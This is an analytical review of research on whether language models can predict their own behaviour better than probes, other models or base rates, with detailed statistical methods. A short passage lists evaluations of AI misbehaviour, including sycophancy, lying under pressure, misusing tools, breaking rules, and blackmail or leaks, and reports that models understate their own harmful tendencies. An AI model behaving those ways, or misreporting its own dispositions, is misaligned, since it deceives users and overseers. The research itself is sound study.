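Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran one check in which the 30 examples and the test questions presented the false claim in different ways, so a model couldn't succeed by learning that, say, claims credited to an encyclopedia get a high label. Accuracy barely fell, from 0.47 to 0.45. This rules out one shortcut, but not the one Singh and colleagues found, since their probes had no information about how the prompt presented the claim. In another check, models predicted their own labels better than each other's on questions where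 the two models' labels differed.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues altered Gemma's activations while leaving the text unchanged. When they added an activation encoding the false answer, Gemma's predictions of "high" for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. Adding an unrelated activation had little effect. A predictor that used only the text would have made the same predictions as before, so the researchers take the change as evidence of monitoring.

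Singh and colleagues reply that the model may be estimating the label from the names, and that the added activation disturbs this estimate. For example, if a model gives higher labels to names it represents strongly, strengthening its representation of "Fiat" will raise the label. This limited point seems right. The experiment shows that the activation affects the report, as activations affect everything a model writes, but it doesn't show that the model is reporting on the activation.

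### Is the hypothetical just a rephrased question?

In an online discussion of Binder and colleagues' work, a commenter raised a related objection to their self-prediction test. Suppose a model has to say what the third letter of its response would be if it had to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". The commenter suggested that training had taught the models to ignore the hypothetical and answer a simpler question, "What is the third letter of the next country?" If the model would continue with "Honduras", it can then reply "n" without considering its own behaviour. On this view, a model predicts itself better than others do only because it tends to give the same answer when someone rewords the question.

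The researchers pointed out that models do badly on these questions before training, which would be odd if the hypothetical were just a rewording. The commenter answered that the hypothetical confuses untrained models and that training teaches them to ignore it. The researchers also argued that "Honduras" and "n" are different outputs, so the model has to take an extra step. The commenter accepted this but considered it only ordinary two-step reasoning, like naming the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton".

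One of the researchers agreed that the words "if you were asked" may not matter, and that the models may predict their own answers through two-step reasoning. But the researchers think the first step is different when a model predicts itself. Any capable model can work out who the president's mother was because the training text contains the facts, but nothing in that text establishes which country this particular model will name. The researchers trained a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour, but it still predicted that behaviour less well than the first model did, and more examples eventually stopped helping.

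How well this reply works depends on the question. If a model has to predict the first letter of its answer to "What is the capital of France?", anyone who knows the capital can use the same shortcut of working out the answer and reading off its first letter, so a correct prediction reveals nothing about the model. Exam questions are mostly like this, at least for models that usually get them right. The list of countries has no correct continuation, so the shortcut succeeds only if it leads to the country this model would name. Singh and colleagues accept that working out one's own response internally and then reading off a letter meets their condition for privileged access.

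The dispute is then whether this counts as introspection. The commenter wanted evidence that a model can predict its behaviour from general facts about itself. For example, a model that dislikes violent films should know, without writing a review of one, that its review would be negative. This was one of the predictions on which most of Binder and colleagues' models had done no better than always guessing the most common answer.

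The experimenter could easily measure how much the hypothetical contributes by asking the trained model directly for the third letter of the next country and scoring the replies against the same recorded behaviour. If these replies were as accurate as the replies to the hypothetical question, the model's accuracy would not be evidence that it treats questions about itself differently from questions about countries.

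### The immediate answer as a baseline

The direct question is a more natural baseline when the model reasons at length before the behaviour to be predicted. For their ethical-dilemma task, Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas by combining moral conflicts, relationships, settings and complications. They kept the 196 on which three language-model judges disagreed strongly, which removed cases where the better option is obvious to any reader.

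The prediction prompt asked the model how a "future version of yourself" would conclude after reasoning step by step. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 30% when it answers immediately and 60% after reasoning, and its prediction is 45%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reasoned answer is 0.05 for the prediction and 0.19 for the immediate answer, so the prediction seems to capture part of the change that reasoning would bring.

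The immediate answer contains everything the model gets from a first reading, including its own initial leaning. But a predictor doesn't need self-knowledge to be more accurate than this baseline. If reasoning tends to make chatbots favour honesty over loyalty, anyone who knew this could adjust the immediate answer towards honesty.

The wording of the prediction prompt may also improve the answer. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues found that this prompt spread the model's attention more widely over the text. Copying the wider attention pattern into the run that produced the immediate answer accounted for about 24% of the difference between the two answers. They conjecture that wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma, as reasoning would. If so, the model may be giving a more considered opinion, which would tend to be closer to its reasoned choice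 even if it was not predicting anything. A fourth prompt, asking for a careful but immediate answer and mentioning no future self, would help separate the two explanations.

### When a probe ties with the model, and when it loses

If a question-only probe scores as well as the model, the model's score isn't evidence of privileged access, though the model may still have it. Singh and colleagues make this point about their own results, which show that the published scores can be reached without privileged access, but not that every version of these tests would have the same flaw.

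A probe shows what information is available, which may differ from what the model uses. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, using probes on activations instead of input embeddings. They altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked it which sentence it was. Early in the model's training, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered correctly 11.1% of the time, which is chance. Similarly, the names in a question may predict a label even if the model didn't rely on them.

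A probe and a model with equal scores can also be right about different questions. Suppose each gets 60 of 100 yes/no questions right. If they are right about the same 60, the model's predictions add nothing to the probe's. But suppose the model is right about 36 of the 60 that the probe gets right and 24 of the 40 that it gets wrong. The model is then 60% accurate in both groups, so its predictions contain information that the probe's don't. When the two agree, they are right 69% of the time. An experimenter can check for this by adding the model's prediction to the probe's inputs and seeing whether the probe's accuracy on new questions improves.

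Even if a model outperformed a question-only baseline, that would not establish privileged access, since the model may just extract more information from the question. A probe on averaged embeddings, for example, can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

In Rubin and colleagues' task, the model can't get the answer by reading, because the text is the same whichever sentence they alter. The fully trained version of their model got 89.6% right, so it must have used something other than the text, though it's a separate question what it detected. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test in which models had to say whether someone had tampered with their activations. Gemma 3 27B reported tampering in 11% of the trials where it had happened, and in 49% of the trials where the experimenters had only added text telling the model to be obsessed with some topic.

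## When should another model's predictions be the baseline?

An experimenter can test for privileged access by training a second language model on thousands of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the second model still predicts that behaviour less accurately than the first model does, the first model may be using information that is in neither the question nor the examples.

### Training one model to predict another

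Binder and colleagues first trained Llama 70B to predict its own behaviour. This training slightly changed that behaviour, so they used the trained Llama's answers to train GPT-4o to predict it. GPT-4o got the same number and mix of examples as Llama. Both models then predicted Llama's behaviour on datasets that neither had trained on. The experimenters also ran the test with the models' roles reversed.

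| Predictor | Accuracy in predicting Llama 70B | Accuracy in predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Llama predicts itself 16.7 points better than GPT-4o predicts it, and GPT-4o predicts itself 12.8 points better than Llama predicts it. Both comparisons are needed, because either gap alone might only show that one model is the better predictor. Comparing Llama's accuracy on itself with its accuracy on GPT-4o would also be inconclusive, because Llama's behaviour might just be easier to predict. Averaging the two self-predictions and the two cross-predictions roughly cancels out these differences, since each model appears once as predictor and once as target in both averages. The averages are 49.0% for self-prediction and 34.2% for cross-prediction, a self-advantage of about 15 points.

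Giving the second model more examples did not close the gap. When the experimenters varied the number from 1,000 to 30,000, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000. This is higher than the 31.8% in the main comparison and would reduce Llama's advantage from 17 points to 13. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting GPT-4 levelled off at 36.2%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy.

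Each example gave only the model's most likely answer, so the examples didn't show either model how likely the alternatives were. Self-prediction training still cut Llama's average error in predicting the probabilities of its answers from 23.0 to 8.7 for the second letter of animal names, while cross-prediction training brought the error down only to 21.3. Llama's advantage was also clear for the first word of its reply, but not for two other properties, one of which was whether it would choose the option that matched a given ethical stance.

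The experimenters also tested whether a model's self-predictions matched its current answers better than its earlier ones. They further trained the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it answered other prompts. On prompts where its answer had changed, its self-predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. If it had only been repeating facts about itself from the earlier training, its predictions should have matched the old answers more often.

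An outside observer can also predict a model better than the model predicts itself because the observer is more capable. GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 points better than other models did, and on the datasets used in training, stronger models predicted it better than it predicted itself. GPT-3.5 might have had information that they lacked and still predicted less accurately, because it was worse at picking out the second letter of a word it hadn't written down.

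### The case where the other model does as well

Llama 70B learned to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". It was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for always naming the more common outcome. But GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted the same outcomes with 76.5% accuracy.

The conclusion depends on which baseline the reader uses. Llama's predictions beat the fixed guess by 24.5 points, so they clearly vary with the question in the right way. But they aren't evidence that Llama knows anything about itself that GPT-4o couldn't learn from examples. GPT-4o may do as well because Llama tends to back down on hard questions, and any capable model can recognize a hard question. The two-point difference between them may be luck, but even a tie would provide no evidence of privileged access.

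As with a probe, a tie doesn't prove that Llama has no such access, since the two models might have been right about different questions. But the result should disappoint anyone who hopes that models can report dispositions their developers couldn't otherwise discover. Sycophancy is one of the behaviours in the study closest to what those developers would want to ask about, and Llama had no advantage in predicting its own.

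### Is self-advantage only similarity?

Similarity alone should give a model some advantage in predicting itself, because a model that predicts others by working out what it would say itself will do best on those most like it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore tests whether a model's answers fit its own behaviour any better than its similarity to other models would predict.

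They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, without training them in self-prediction. In the first experiment, they gave each model pairs of sentences that were nearly identical, but only one of each pair was grammatical. They measured the model's preference directly, by how much more probability it assigned to one sentence than to the other. They also asked it questions, such as which sentence was better English, and recorded how strongly it favoured each reply. They then correlated each model's replies with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model.

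One experiment used only the 294 of 1,048 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. If all the models prefer the same sentence, a model's replies can't match its own preference better than they match another model's. A second experiment, about which of two words better continues a text, included nonsense sentences and random strings of words for the same reason, since neither has a correct continuation for the models to agree on.

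The models included versions of the same model trained from different random starting points, which are about as similar as two models can be. A model's replies fitted its own preferences no better than they fitted those of another such version. Only the correlations with unrelated models were significantly lower, by 0.03. Song and colleagues also measured similarity by how closely two models' direct preferences matched. When they controlled for this similarity, a model's replies fitted its own preferences slightly worse than expected. The second experiment gave much the same result.

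A weakness of this second analysis is that it would show no special effect for the model itself even if the model's replies reproduced its own preferences perfectly. The replies would then correlate with another model's preferences exactly as strongly as the two models' preferences correlate with each other, perhaps 0.9 for a close relative and 0.5 for a distant one. The replies' correlation with the model's own preferences would be 1, and so would the model's similarity to itself, so this point would lie on the same straight line as the others.

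The analysis can show whether a model's replies reflect what is peculiar to that model as well as they reflect what models have in common. In these models, they apparently did not. The plainest evidence against accurate self-report is that the correlation between a model's replies and its own preferences on the sentence pairs never exceeded 0.25.

Song and colleagues suggest that the earlier study found a self-advantage because it trained the models to predict themselves and didn't control for similarity. They also acknowledge that other settings, such as larger closed models, might give a positive result. A direct test would repeat the training experiment with a near-twin as the second model, which neither study did. The earlier results are weak evidence against the similarity explanation. With enough examples, GPT-4o predicted GPT-4, from the same company, hardly better than it predicted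 Llama (36.2% against 35.2%), though two models from one company don't necessarily behave alike.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey accepts from the two studies that models are better at modelling themselves, and attributes this to a model's privileged access to the abstractions it has learned. He thinks this doesn't demonstrate introspection, which would involve the model being explicitly aware of how it is processing something. Song and colleagues find no evidence of privileged access, but they agree that the results don't establish introspection.

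Much of this dispute depends on which model is the observer. GPT-4o lacks the abstractions that Llama has learned, but a near-twin of Llama probably has most of them. If a model predicts its own answers better than an unrelated observer does, it probably has information that is missing from the question and the examples. We can conclude that this information is specific to that one model only if it also beats a near-twin.

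### Predicting behaviour across many situations

The questions in the studies so far each concern one reply or one pair of sentences. Blandfort and Pawar instead ask how often a model will do something in different situations. Their nine evaluations cover demographic bias, exam performance, giving in to a user's pushback, choosing wrong answers for points, misusing tools, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, handing customers over to a human, and extreme scenarios involving blackmail, leaks or letting someone die. They tested six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models. They count these as twelve models because they tested each frontier model both with and without reasoning.

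Each evaluation contains several situations, such as exam subjects, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across them. The table shows the average score over models and evaluations.

| Prediction | Information given | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general | Description of the situation | +0.16 |
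| The model's answer about itself | Its measured rates in other situations | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's answer about the model | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself | The exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general | The exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves | The exact test questions | +0.35 |
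| Average of other models' measured behaviour | No questions asked | +0.53 |

More information improves predictions, but asking the model about itself doesn't. When models see the exact test questions, the difference between asking about "you" and asking about AI agents in general is −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any benefit of asking about the model itself is probably small.

Some of the lead that other models' answers have, at +0.35, is probably due to averaging, since the errors of several predictors partly cancel out. The lead is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that other models predict a model's behaviour better than the model itself does. A fairer comparison uses one predictor at a time. A model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with another model's behaviour (for a slightly different selection of cases), so the self-advantage was +0.02.

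The frontier models did no better. When they were given only a description, their answers about themselves scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models' did, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. When they saw the exact questions, their predictions matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

Equal scores don't show that self-knowledge is absent if a model asked about AI agents in general just imagines what it would do itself, as it may. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar removed "you" and "your" from everything except the test items. The correlations were still nearly equal, at +0.37 when asking about the model and +0.38 when asking about a typical assistant.

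But the objection has some support from another of their experiments, in which each model predicted how well various named models would do on exam questions it could see. On a first set of data, models' predictions under their own name correlated with their performance at +0.41, compared with +0.21 for predictions about other models. But the predictions about other models correlated better with the predictor's own performance (+0.28) than with that of the model it was asked about (+0.21). The predictor seems to have worked through the exam questions and partly reported how it would do itself, whichever model the question named. Blandfort and Pawar accept this as a kind of privileged information, though not as reported self-knowledge. The pattern may also have been due to chance, because the advantage of self-predictions nearly vanished on the final test data (+0.43 against +0.40).

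If the pattern is real, it also matters for the trained comparisons. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's answers using questions addressed to "you", so GPT-4o may have had to suppress its own answers, which Llama didn't have to do when predicting itself. They expected tens of thousands of training examples to overcome this problem, and early experiments supported that expectation, but any remaining difficulty would make Llama's advantage in predicting itself look larger than it is.

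### How much is specific to one model?

A model can't have an advantage in predicting itself if all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of each behaviour is specific to one model. They correlate a model's measured rates with the average rates of the other models, and call the result r. They also estimate a noise ceiling, c, the best correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. The model-specific share is

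1 − (r / c)²

The square of a correlation is the share of variation that one quantity accounts for in another. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the other models' behaviour accounts for (0.6 / 0.9)², or 44%, of the variation that can be reliably measured. The remaining 56% is specific to the model.

The estimated share is only about 4% for exam performance, since models mostly find the same subjects hard. It is about 10% for choosing wrong answers for points, and about 97% for breaking the airline's rules. Exam performance therefore gives a model little chance to show a self-advantage. The airline evaluation gives it much more, yet models that saw the opening of each task predicted their own behaviour with a correlation of only +0.11. Even this result is weak evidence, because each model was tested on just seven situations and had to predict a long conversation from its opening.

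Other models' average behaviour predicts a model's behaviour more than twice as well as its own answers do (+0.53 against +0.24). Blandfort and Pawar use this average to separate shared behaviour from model-specific behaviour, and say it isn't a baseline that self-prediction has to beat.

Suppose, for example, that the average of other models' behaviour has a correlation of 0.8 with a model's behaviour, and that the model knows only how it departs from that average. Its predictions could then have a correlation of at most 0.6 with its behaviour. That is 0.2 below the average's, even though the model has information the average lacks. If its predictions reached 0.6, adding them to the average would give a perfect forecast. The average is also computed from measurements of real behaviour, which the predicting model hasn't seen.

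The test of self-knowledge is whether a model's answers predict anything that the other models' average doesn't. Blandfort and Pawar measure this with a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after removing what the average already predicts. It was +0.04 for answers based on a description, with an interval that includes zero. For answers based on the exact questions it was +0.12, with an interval from +0.05 to +0.20, and most of this came from the evaluations of demographic bias and of giving in to pushback. This is the study's most favourable result for self-knowledge, but it isn't proof, because a model could get the same result by reading the questions in a way that the other models' average doesn't capture.

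The average is a fair baseline for a developer who only wants a forecast. If several similar models have already gone through an evaluation, their results will probably predict a new model's behaviour better than the new model's own account.

### When training changes the behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how often the models agreed with various kinds of statement. They then asked each model to predict how often it would agree with kinds it hadn't seen in training, and scored its predictions against its behaviour before and after training. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at +0.949 with its behaviour before training and at +0.851 with its behaviour after, so scoring them against the old records would have overstated its self-knowledge.

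Llama's behaviour changed the most, and Blandfort and Pawar say the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be. But in their figures, Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour (+0.934) better than its old (+0.736), so that description seems to fit Qwen better. Llama's result agrees with the experiment in which GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed answers.

Training can also make a model easier to predict from other models' behaviour. On the demographic-bias evaluation, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.218 after training. The correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's rose by 0.126, because Llama now behaved more like them. Only the difference, 0.092, counts as a gain in self-knowledge. When the researchers instead trained Llama to predict properties of single replies, as Binder and colleagues had done, the difference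 was essentially zero.

That second kind of training worked well on its intended task. Llama's accuracy in predicting its own replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. Always naming the most common answer would have scored 43.2% for Llama and 42.6% for Qwen3-30B. But the models barely improved at predicting their behaviour across situations. The correlation for Llama's self-reports went from +0.18 to +0.19.

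Blandfort and Pawar tentatively suggest that a model works out its reply to a prompt while reading it, so training only has to teach the model to report something already in its activations. On their account, how often the model does something across many situations isn't represented while it reads a single question, so training can only teach it facts about particular kinds of question. This would explain why a model could have an advantage in predicting its next word but none in predicting how often it will give in to pressure. But Llama's gain of nearly 28 points isn't in itself evidence of privileged access, because no second model was trained to predict the same replies.

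### Two benchmarks that point in different directions

Naphade and colleagues found that models without training in self-prediction predicted themselves better, on average, than other models predicted them. The advantage held even for Qwen3-235B, which was comparatively bad at predicting itself.

The other models are a weaker baseline here than in the training experiments. They weren't trained on the target's behaviour, so they might have predicted it less accurately only because they lacked evidence that would have been easy to provide. The comparison also doesn't control for how similar the predictor is to the target. Because the benchmark uses tasks on which models give different answers, this similarity gives a model a larger advantage when it predicts itself.

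In the secret-word task, for example, the copy of the model that guesses the word shares all the associations that went into the clues. Even without any knowledge of how it tends to write clues, it may therefore do better than another model. A nearly identical model would probably do almost as well.

Zeng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about models they had trained on a mixture of self-prediction tasks. In experiments where predictions transferred between models, they found that the gains from training were best understood as better prediction of behaviour, not direct evidence of privileged access. Many of their tasks involve predicting the effect of an edit to the prompt. As with the question "Are you sure?", this may depend more on recognizing a persuasive or distracting edit than on anything peculiar to one model.

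The evidence for a self-advantage is strongest after training and for short replies with no correct answer, such as the next animal in a list. It is weak or absent for general tendencies and for behaviour that a reader can largely infer from the question. Even the favourable results come from comparisons with unrelated models, and none shows that a model would predict its own answers better than a nearly identical model would.

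### People predicting themselves

Psychologists have long compared people's predictions about themselves with predictions made by others. Zeng and colleagues cite Epley and Dunning (2000) for the finding that people are systematically biased when they predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) summarizes laboratory studies in which people overestimated how often they would act generously but predicted other people's generosity fairly accurately. One reason is that people consult base rates when predicting what others will do, but rely on their plans when predicting their own behavior and neglect how similar plans have turned out.

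Language models show a similar bias. In the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar found that models given only a description stated rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On exam performance, where a high rate is good, the models stated higher rates for themselves.

In the laboratory, then, an observer who uses base rates is a hard baseline to beat. Chen and colleagues tested whether this also holds outside the laboratory, using Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. A market's price serves as the crowd's estimate of an event's probability. They studied 6,150 markets in which 1,660 users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday.

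The crowd was too optimistic. The final prices implied a "yes" 49.4% of the time, but the answer was "yes" only 45.0% of the time, a gap of 4.4 points. For markets about external events, the gap was 0.9 points. Most markets opened at 50%, and on the first day observers moved the prices for external events down towards the rate at which they happen. They didn't make the same correction for people's goals, even when the person never traded. Markets about outcomes that the person wouldn't want, such as a relapse, weren't overpriced.

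An outside observer is a good baseline only if it has relevant base rates and uses them. Strangers on Manifold could see a person's goals and their record on earlier ones, but they knew little about the person's habits or current progress, and often had no obvious set of similar cases for comparison. A second language model that hasn't seen the first one's behaviour doesn't even have a record of its past behaviour to use.

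The people asking the questions had information that the observers lacked. Their own trades accounted for 38% of the movement towards the eventual outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of markets about external events, and much of the askers' share came late. Traders who had interacted with the person asking before were no better than strangers at picking the winning side. A correction for the crowd's optimism, learned from earlier markets, improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, because the prices didn't distinguish well between the goals people would reach and those they wouldn't.

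## When is a margin over the baseline more than luck, and how large could it have been?

A small margin over any baseline may be luck. Suppose a model correctly predicts its own answers to 63% of 500 questions, while always naming its most common answer scores 60%. The simplest check is to treat 60% as fixed and calculate how far a score would typically fall from it by chance. This distance, called the standard error, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 points. The 3-point margin is about 1.4 standard errors, and a predictor whose true accuracy was 60% would score at least 63% about 9% of the time.

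This calculation ignores the fact that the model and the fixed guess faced the same questions. Taking that into account gives a sharper answer.

### Counting only the departures

When the model predicts its most common answer, it and the fixed guess are right or wrong together. A gap can open only where the model predicts something else. Such a departure gains a point if the model is right and loses one if the most common answer was right after all. If some third answer was right, both predictions are wrong and the departure is neutral. With n questions, the margin is therefore

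(departures that gain − departures that lose) / n

Suppose the model's prediction differs from the baseline's on 80 of the 500 questions. Of these 80, only the model is right on 40, only the baseline is right on 25, and both are wrong on 15. The margin is (40 − 25) / 500, or 3 percentage points, the same as before.

If the departures were no better than the fixed guess, each of the 65 that gain or lose would be equally likely to do either. The chance of at least 40 gains would then be the same as that of at least 40 heads in 65 tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.041. An experimenter who would also have reported a deficit should double this to 0.082. Statisticians call this the sign test, or the exact McNemar test. It gives stronger evidence than the first calculation because it leaves out the 420 questions on which the two predictions were identical.

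The same margin can be convincing or worthless, depending on how many departures produced it:

| Gains | Losses | Margin on 500 questions | Chance of at least this many gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 3 points | 0.00003 |
| 40 | 25 | 3 points | 0.041 |
| 115 | 100 | 3 points | 0.17 |

Experimenters should therefore report the gains and losses along with the margin. A model that rarely departs from the baseline can't produce convincing evidence. If gains and losses are equally likely, the probability of five gains without a loss is 1/32, or 0.031. With only four, it is 1/16, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 however many questions the test contains.

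Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same kind of pairing for comparing two models and gives formulas for the standard error. In the example, the paired standard error is 1.6 points, while treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give 3.1. The paired 95% interval for the margin runs from −0.1 to +6.1 points, so the data are compatible with no advantage or with one twice as large as measured.

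The upper end of the interval matters most when a study finds no advantage. Blandfort and Pawar decided before their final test to treat an advantage of less than 0.05 in correlation as negligible. The interval for the advantage of asking a model about itself instead of about AI agents in general ended at +0.03, so any advantage was negligible by that standard. The interval for the advantage of frontier models over smaller ones ended at +0.17, so they say only that they detected no improvement.

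Their study has a different unit of comparison, since each model has one correlation for each evaluation. If two methods were equally good, each difference between them could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so they try every combination of signs and count how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. With five models there are only 32 combinations, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06, even if one method does better on every model. For comparisons this small they rely mainly on intervals.

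### Shuffling the predictions

A model's predictions can contain real information about particular questions and still be less accurate than always guessing its most common answer, as the example of a thousand prompt edits showed. A permutation test can detect such information. The experimenter shuffles which prediction goes with which question, recalculates the accuracy, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of all the scores, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one.

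Suppose the 500 answers in the first example were split 60/25/15, and the model's 80 departures from the fixed guess were 50 predictions of the second answer and 30 of the third. Shuffled predictions would be right 53.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The model's 63% is nearly seven standard deviations above that, so its predictions almost certainly depend on the questions, although the evidence that they beat the fixed guess is borderline.

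The two tests can give opposite results. In the example of a thousand edits, the model had 30 gains and 70 losses compared with always predicting "no change", and a fair coin would give a result this bad only about once in 25,000 tries. But shuffled predictions would correctly flag 5 edits on average, with a standard deviation of 2, so the model's 30 correct flags are far more than luck would produce.

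Shuffling also gives a chance level for scores whose expected value is hard to calculate. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, compares its scores with the averages from 10,000 shuffles instead of with zero, because some of the scores are positive even when the variables are unrelated. If a score depends on a trained classifier, the experimenter has to retrain the classifier after each shuffle, as that study did.

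The experimenter should shuffle only within each type of question. Otherwise, a model that knows only the usual answer to each type will pass easily. Passing the test is no stronger evidence of privileged access than beating the fixed guess.

### Questions that rise and fall together

All these calculations assume that each question is a separate piece of evidence, which is often false in self-prediction tests. Suppose an experimenter asks a model for the first letter of the animal it would name, then the second letter, then whether the word starts with a vowel. A model that correctly predicts it would name "elephant" will get all three right, but those three correct answers reflect only one successful prediction.

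Suppose the 500 questions consist of five questions about each of 100 prompts. Each question scores +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and two scores for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the margin is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large as for independent questions, so the 500 questions contain about as much information as 167 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.8 points, which is only slightly smaller than the 3-point margin.

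Errors of this size seem to be common in evaluations. *evalci* (2026) cites Miller's finding that allowing for such grouping can make standard errors more than three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical published standard errors are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

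The correction could matter for one of Binder and colleagues' results. GPT-3.5 predicted itself 0.8 points better than other models predicted it, with a p-value of 0.002. That implies a standard error of about a quarter of a point. If the true standard error were twice as large, the p-value would be about 0.12. The study's larger advantages, of 13 and 17 points, would remain significant under any plausible correction.

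The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, rather than individual paraphrases. In a self-prediction test, the group would be a prompt with all the questions about it, and a permutation test would likewise shuffle each prompt's predictions as a block.

Prompts that share a template form a larger kind of group. Binder and colleagues' held-out animal prompts all have the form "What's the next animal?" followed by a short list. Thousands of them can give a precise estimate of how well a model predicts itself on lists of animals, but they provide little evidence about whether it would do as well on another kind of prompt. For that claim, each of the six held-out datasets is closer to a single observation. If a model beat the baseline on all six, a one-sided sign test would give a p-value of 1/64, or 0.016, however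 many prompts each dataset contained.

The baseline is also uncertain. The paired test accounts for luck in how often the most common answer occurs, because the fixed guess and the model face the same questions, but it doesn't account for luck in which answer is chosen as the fixed guess. An experimenter who can't choose that answer on separate data can resample the prompts and choose it again in each resample. The resulting interval reflects uncertainty about the choice, but resampling doesn't remove the bias from choosing and scoring on the same answers.

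If a baseline depends on a random draw and its average score can't be calculated with a formula, the experimenter should report the mean and standard deviation of many runs. *Worse than Random* (2026) recommends this for tests of methods that select useful features from a dataset, after finding that the best and worst random selections differed by up to about 0.2 on one measure. The same advice applies to a question-only classifier, because its score depends on which questions the experimenter trained it on.

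### The best of many tries

Experimenters often try several wordings of the self-prediction question and report the one that scores best. Even if every wording does no better than guessing, the best score will usually be above chance. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that the best of t prompts should be compared with the best of t random guessers.

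Its expected score is easy to derive. Suppose each guesser is right on each of n questions with probability p, and let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets k or fewer right, which comes from the binomial distribution. The best of t independent guessers gets k or fewer right only if all of them do, which has probability F(k)ᵗ. The probability that the best one gets exactly k right is therefore F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ, and its expected score is

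(1/n) × the sum over k of k × [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ]

On 100 yes/no questions, the best score among random guessers is typically 50% with one guesser and 57.5% with ten. As a rough check, one guesser's score has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of ten draws is usually about one and a half standard deviations above the average. The effect shrinks quickly with more questions. With 1,000 questions, it takes more than 10,000 guessers for the best score to typically reach 57.5%.

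Yauney and Mimno applied this to six small language models and 16 multiple-choice tasks, with at most 200 questions per task. The prompts contained one, two or four solved examples. For each combination of model, task and number of examples, they tried up to 200 sets of examples and kept the best score. Of the 288 best scores, 255 were above ordinary chance, but 56 of those (22%) did not exceed the best score expected from the same number of random guessers. Five of the tasks accounted for 51 of the 56, so the correction matters mainly for tasks on which the models barely beat chance.

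The correction made less difference to other researchers' published results. Where those researchers had picked the best of ten wordings, 3% of the above-chance results on one set of tasks and 6% on another failed to beat the stronger baseline. Where they had picked the best of 320 templates, 5 of 51 failed. Readers usually can't make the correction themselves, because they don't know t, the number of prompts tried. In a sample of 20 conference papers, three reported the best score over several prompts, and only one of those three gave the number.

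The stronger baseline gave fewer false positives than ordinary chance, but it also rejected more prompts that worked. Yauney and Mimno held back a quarter of each task's questions and checked whether the winning prompt also beat chance on those. Comparing the prompt's original score with ordinary chance predicted the result correctly 82% of the time, and comparing it with the stronger baseline did so 79% of the time. The more lenient standard was usually right because most winning prompts (73%) really were better than chance.

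The same reasoning corrects a p-value for picking the best of several attempts. If one guesser reaches a given score with probability q, the best of t independent guessers reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ. The probability of scoring at least 60 out of 100 on yes/no questions is 0.028 for one guesser and 0.25 for the best of ten. The earlier model with 40 gains and 25 losses had a p-value of 0.041. If its prompt was the best of ten tried, the corrected p-value is about 0.34.

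Less of this applies when some answers are much more common than others. Yauney and Mimno's formula still describes guessers that pick each answer with equal probability, but they are the wrong baseline when one answer dominates. Choosing the best of ten predictors that always name the most common answer doesn't raise the score, because all ten score the same.

A predictor can beat the baseline by luck only when it departs from the most common answer, and when one answer dominates, random departures lower its score on average. Suppose the answers to 100 questions split 80/20, and a predictor names the rarer answer on ten questions chosen at random. It scores 74% on average, and the best of ten such predictors scores about 78%, still below the baseline's 80%. With fewer departures the best of ten does slightly better, but on average it never beats the baseline by as much as one point. With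 an even split, picking the best of ten random guessers gained 7.5 points.

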